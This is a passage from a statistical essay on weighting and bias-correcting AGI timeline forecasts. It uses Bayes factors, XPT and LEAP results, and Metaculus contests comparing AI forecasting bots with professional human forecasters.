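These are the odds that Nadia's way of forecasting is right rather than Tom's, assuming one of them is. The listener can use them directly as weights in a linear pool. Published logarithmic scores in effect provide such weights already, because the difference between two people's total scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them.

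### From 65 to 1 down to 3 to 1

How much weight the XPT's four resolved AI benchmark questions should shift between forecasters depends heavily on whether the outcomes are independent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave, and the ratio of the domain experts' probability to the superforecasters' is 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Mathematical Olympiad. If the outcomes are independent, these ratios can be multiplied, and they favour the experts by about 65 to 1. A listener who had trusted the two groups equally would then give the experts more than 98% of the weight.

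That is far too much, because multiplying is correct only if each new result is a fresh surprise. The probability of two results together is:

P(MATH and MMLU) = P(MATH) × P(MMLU, given MATH)

The forecasters gave only a separate probability for each result. A superforecaster who had learned in 2022 that AI would soon do very well on MATH would surely have raised her forecast for MMLU, and so would an expert. If both would have raised it to nearly 100%, the likelihood ratio for MMLU given MATH is close to 1, and the MMLU result adds almost no evidence. If all four results count as one surprise, the Bayes factor is between 2 and 4, with a typical value of 2.8, and the experts get about three-quarters of the weight.

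The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the domain experts gave 9%. (The 3% quoted earlier seems to cover a broader group of experts.) Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. A Bayes factor of 2.8 in favor of the domain experts raises this to 7%, and a factor of 65 raises it to 9%.

The calculation is only illustrative. Members of each group forecast in different ways, and some superforecasters must have done better on these questions than some experts. The result also depends heavily on the choice of questions. On climate technology the experts did worse than the superforecasters, and over all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone interested in AI has good reason to count only the AI questions, but a reader who chooses questions after seeing the answers can make almost anyone look like the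 best forecaster.

### Does accuracy over two years point to a timeline?

A forecaster's track record on benchmarks helps us weight their AGI dates only if the same beliefs produced both forecasts. The XPT's organisers hoped to find that the most accurate short-run forecasters favoured one side of the long-run disputes. They divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

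Participants with strong and weak short-run forecasting skill held much the same range of long-run views, so weighting people by their scores would hardly have changed the group's answer. That doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. The test was also rather indirect, since it concerned risks instead of AGI dates and the scores combined questions about AI, weapons and climate.

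AI Digest's survey is closer to the question about timelines. People who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than the others, but the difference could be due to chance, even though Epoch AI found that they tended to predict higher benchmark scores. That link isn't inevitable, because some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while others expect them to rise quickly but doubt that high scores bring AGI much closer.

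Epoch AI considers this second reason a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. RE-Bench shows why somebody might hold Erdil's view. An AI could beat human experts on it and still be unable to automate their jobs, because the benchmark's machine-learning problems are tidy, give quick feedback and involve few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

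The next table uses invented numbers to show how this affects a listener. She initially thinks there is a 30% chance that people with short timelines are right, then sees a strong benchmark result.

| View | Before | Chance it gave to the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 30% | 60% | 37.5% |
| AGI late, though benchmark scores rise fast | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| AGI late, and benchmark scores rise slowly | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |

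If she had forgotten the middle row and assumed that everyone with long timelines expected slow benchmarks, she would have gone from 30% to 56%. Most of the weight the third view loses goes to the second, under which early AGI is just as unlikely.

### Questions that would separate Lifland from Erdil

A question is discriminating if people with different timelines give it different probabilities because of their beliefs about AGI. For Lifland and Erdil, it would have to be about how AI's test scores translate into real work. One example is whether, by the end of 2028, an AI can do an ordinary remote job for a month with no more supervision than a new employee gets. Another is how long it takes the leading companies to start needing fewer programmers after AI masters a programming benchmark.

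The gain from asking such questions is large. If the right probability is p and the rival forecaster says q, each question is expected to add this much to the logarithm of the Bayes factor:

p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose Lifland would give 60% to some benchmark result and Erdil 50%. Each such question would add about 0.02, on average, to the natural log of the odds in favour of whoever is right, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 150 independent questions. If they gave 50% and 10% to the question about the remote job, six to eight independent questions like it would be enough.

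Few forecasting contests have included questions about how useful AI will be. AI Digest did ask about AI company revenue, which is one measure of usefulness, but Epoch AI suggests that revenue grew faster than people with either short or long timelines had expected, so it is hard to say which side the result favours. The XPT has more promising questions, including ones on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, but they resolve in 2030, too late to help anyone whose plans depend on whether AGI arrives before then. Even in 2030 the answers may not separate the two views, because an economy could take years to show the effects of an AI that can already do most office work.

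LEAP will provide an earlier test. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel for AGI dates and for METR's time horizon at the end of the year, so we will soon be able to check whether panelists with early AGI dates forecast the time horizon better. But the median expert and the median superforecaster gave almost the same horizon (3.4 and 3.5 hours), so the result can't do much to show which of those two groups forecasts better. The horizon is also measured on test tasks, so Erdil, too, could expect it to rise quickly.

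### Records over longer periods

A more direct approach would be to check whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over twenty. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes a study that set priorities for research on AI forecasting using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds. Participants rated how to validate forecasts as both the most important question and the most feasible to study. That question included whether near-term results can validate long-term forecasts before those forecasts resolve, which nobody has yet answered for AI.

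Evidence from other technologies is thin. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review by Fye and colleagues in which about 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. It also describes 18 long-range predictions, 13 of which had turned out right by 2011. The long-range success rates differ so much that they probably depend as much on how precise the predictions were and how generously they were graded as on the forecasters' foresight. Neither result shows whether the same people did well over both short and long periods.

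Because nobody can wait that long, the XPT's organisers also tried a substitute, asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. They hoped that people who understood their opponents' positions would do well. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best predictors gave much lower risks of human extinction by 2100 than the worst. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave 0.4% and the worst fifth 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

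The calmer participants may not understand the debate best, even if they predicted the group's estimates well. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low estimates, so this assumption would help someone with a low estimate predict the group well, while someone who gave 32% would need insight into other people to do equally well.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a later survey on a different subject, gives another reason for doubt. It scored participants on how well they predicted their peers' answers to two questions, and found that this skill was largely unrelated to their beliefs about digital minds. Better predictors tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but no correlation survived correction for the many that the survey tested. Any link would be with the more dramatic view, whereas the earlier study linked the skill to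 the calmer one. Skill at predicting peers' answers therefore looks like a poor substitute for skill at predicting events.

### Correcting a bias instead of changing the weights

Reweighting can only move a pooled forecast within the range of the individual forecasts. In the XPT example, even giving the experts all the weight yields no more than 9% for AGI by 2030, although both groups had underestimated AI progress. If all the forecasters have made the same mistake, the alternative to reweighting is to shift the forecasts themselves.

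The two methods can shift LEAP's dates by different amounts. Among futures in which the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, so reweighting the two groups can move the median by at most three years. In the XPT, domain experts had given the AI results that later occurred an average chance of about 25%. Someone who thought experts were still making an error of that size might treat the year by which experts see a 25% chance of AGI as the real even-odds year. For LEAP's experts that year is 2039, eleven years before their median.

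Forecasts from people who have predicted too early need the opposite correction, a later date. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that assuming anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have worked pretty well. Applying the same one-to-three multiplier to a leader who says AGI is two years away gives two to six years. That is a big extrapolation from promises about the next six months, but it is better than believing leaders completely or ignoring them.

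Researchers already publish corrections of this kind in other fields. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, gives both the experts' medians and a version adjusted for their known pessimism. Readers who distrust the adjustment can use the original medians.

A correction based on past errors fails when those errors don't carry over to the new question. AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the growth they forecast on other questions by 1.9 would have put the SWE-bench Verified score at an impossible 103%. They also forecast that 2% of Americans would call technology the country's biggest problem. The same correction would have raised that to about 3.4%, but the true figure was about 0.6%. An AGI date depends on benchmarks, usefulness and political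 reactions, and the record suggests that people have been too cautious about some of these and too excited about others.

Adjusting forecasts for past errors fails when the forecasters have already corrected themselves. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI passing a set of four tests was 14 years later than the experts'. In LEAP, which used a different question and partly different people, superforecasters expect AGI three years before the experts do. Someone who still shifts superforecasters' dates because of what happened after 2022 may be counting the same surprise twice.

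Top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but they may never have been biased. Astral Codex Ten, after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2026, describes two explanations. Some experts think nothing is wrong, because all AI capabilities are correlated and the misses from 2022 to 2026 may amount to one large stroke of bad luck, which shouldn't be expected to continue. Others suspect that the usual winning method, starting from historical base rates and adjusting a little, works less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power and data.

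Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the second explanation, that the superforecasters' method is biased. She thinks a surprise as large as theirs in the XPT had a 50% chance of happening if the method is biased and a 10% chance if it isn't. Counting the whole episode as one surprise raises her probability of bias to 68%, while counting the four benchmarks as independent would raise it to 99.6%. The single surprise is enough to justify a partial correction. She could, for instance, give the corrected forecast about two-thirds of the weight and the uncorrected forecast one-third, and she should be ready to drop the correction if the next few forecasts predict faster progress than occurs.

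### Choosing a few good forecasters

Where forecasters have long records, choosing the best of them can work much better than pooling everyone. Metaculus runs contests in which AI forecasting bots compete with ten professional forecasters on questions about politics, business, science and other subjects. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

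These scores can be converted into Bayes factors. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If every question worked this way, the full team would have given the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the professionals did, and the ten best bots only 0.3% less. Over 100 independent questions, the Bayes factor in favour of the professionals would be about 176,000 to 1 against the full team, but only 1.3 to 1 against the ten best bots.

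In the spring contest of 173 bots, the top bot finished 4.5 points behind the professionals, while teams of the top two to ten finished about two points behind. Performance then declined as Metaculus added weaker bots, and levelled off at around fifty bots. Metaculus had picked the bots using questions that the professionals didn't answer, so the small teams' good result wasn't just luck from choosing winners in hindsight.

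A crowd gets worse in this way if the newcomers are much less accurate and tend to make the same mistakes. If ten forecasters are each typically off by five years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 1.6 years. If ninety people then join who are each typically off by 20 years, with errors correlated at 0.5, the average of all hundred is typically off by almost 13 years.

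Nobody can test forecasters on enough AI timeline questions to identify the best ones in advance. In the spring contest, even 297 questions were too few to rank the ten best bots reliably. Their average scores ran from 13 to 19, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. With ten questions, about as many as AI Digest could score in its survey, similar intervals would be about 46 points wide, though this comparison is rough because the survey used a different scoring method. With more than 400 respondents, some would also have finished near the top by luck. Cotra's third place in that survey and Kokotajlo's 41st are therefore little reason to prefer her timeline to his.

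A reader can still choose which experts to trust on other grounds, such as knowledge of current AI systems, published reasoning and a willingness to admit mistakes. Cotra did this when she decided to defer to Greenblatt. But the success of the ten best bots is not evidence that this method works, because Metaculus chose them by their scores on many similar questions.

### AI forecasters as further voices

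AI forecasting systems could also supply timelines. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

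Much of AI forecasting systems' advantage comes from doing more research than a person has time for. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives the example of Preseen's system reading Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. In half an hour, such a system can do research that would take him a week, and it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies.

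Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then, a caveat it lists itself. Some of the benchmark's questions also come from prediction markets, and AI systems can see the market price. One model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, so it was doing little more than copying them. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. The Metaculus contests are better evidence of independent skill, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

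On AI progress, the bots have made the same mistakes as people. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Their reliance on base rates may partly explain this. Metaculus tells all of its own bots, which run on dozens of different models, that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice about elections and oil prices, but it could push all of those bots toward late AGI dates.

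Telling a bot to correct for this doesn't seem to help. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts what would happen if someone told an AI forecaster to assume a fast-timelines view such as the AI Futures Project's. They replied that the bot just gives higher numbers on every question about AI, without working out what the view implies. This is a crude bias correction, with the same weakness as multiplying every forecast by 1.9.

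Nobody has tested AI forecasters over decades either. Astral Codex Ten cites only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and those forecasts were made by people. Developers already wipe a bot's memory, give it old data and rerun it on questions with known answers. In principle, they could remove everything an AI knows about recent decades and ask it to forecast them, which would produce a long-range record without waiting decades. No human forecaster could be tested this way. It would be hard to ensure that no trace of later events remained, and even a small leak could look like remarkable foresight.

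For now, a dozen bots that give AGI dates should count as roughly one extra forecaster. Many run on the same few models, and if their errors about AGI have a correlation of 0.8, twelve of them carry as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. A bot that searches the web before answering will also find the dates published by Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, and may repeat them. Its developers could check by asking it twice, once with access to published timelines and once without. The second answer is the better one to pool because it is closer to an independent impression.
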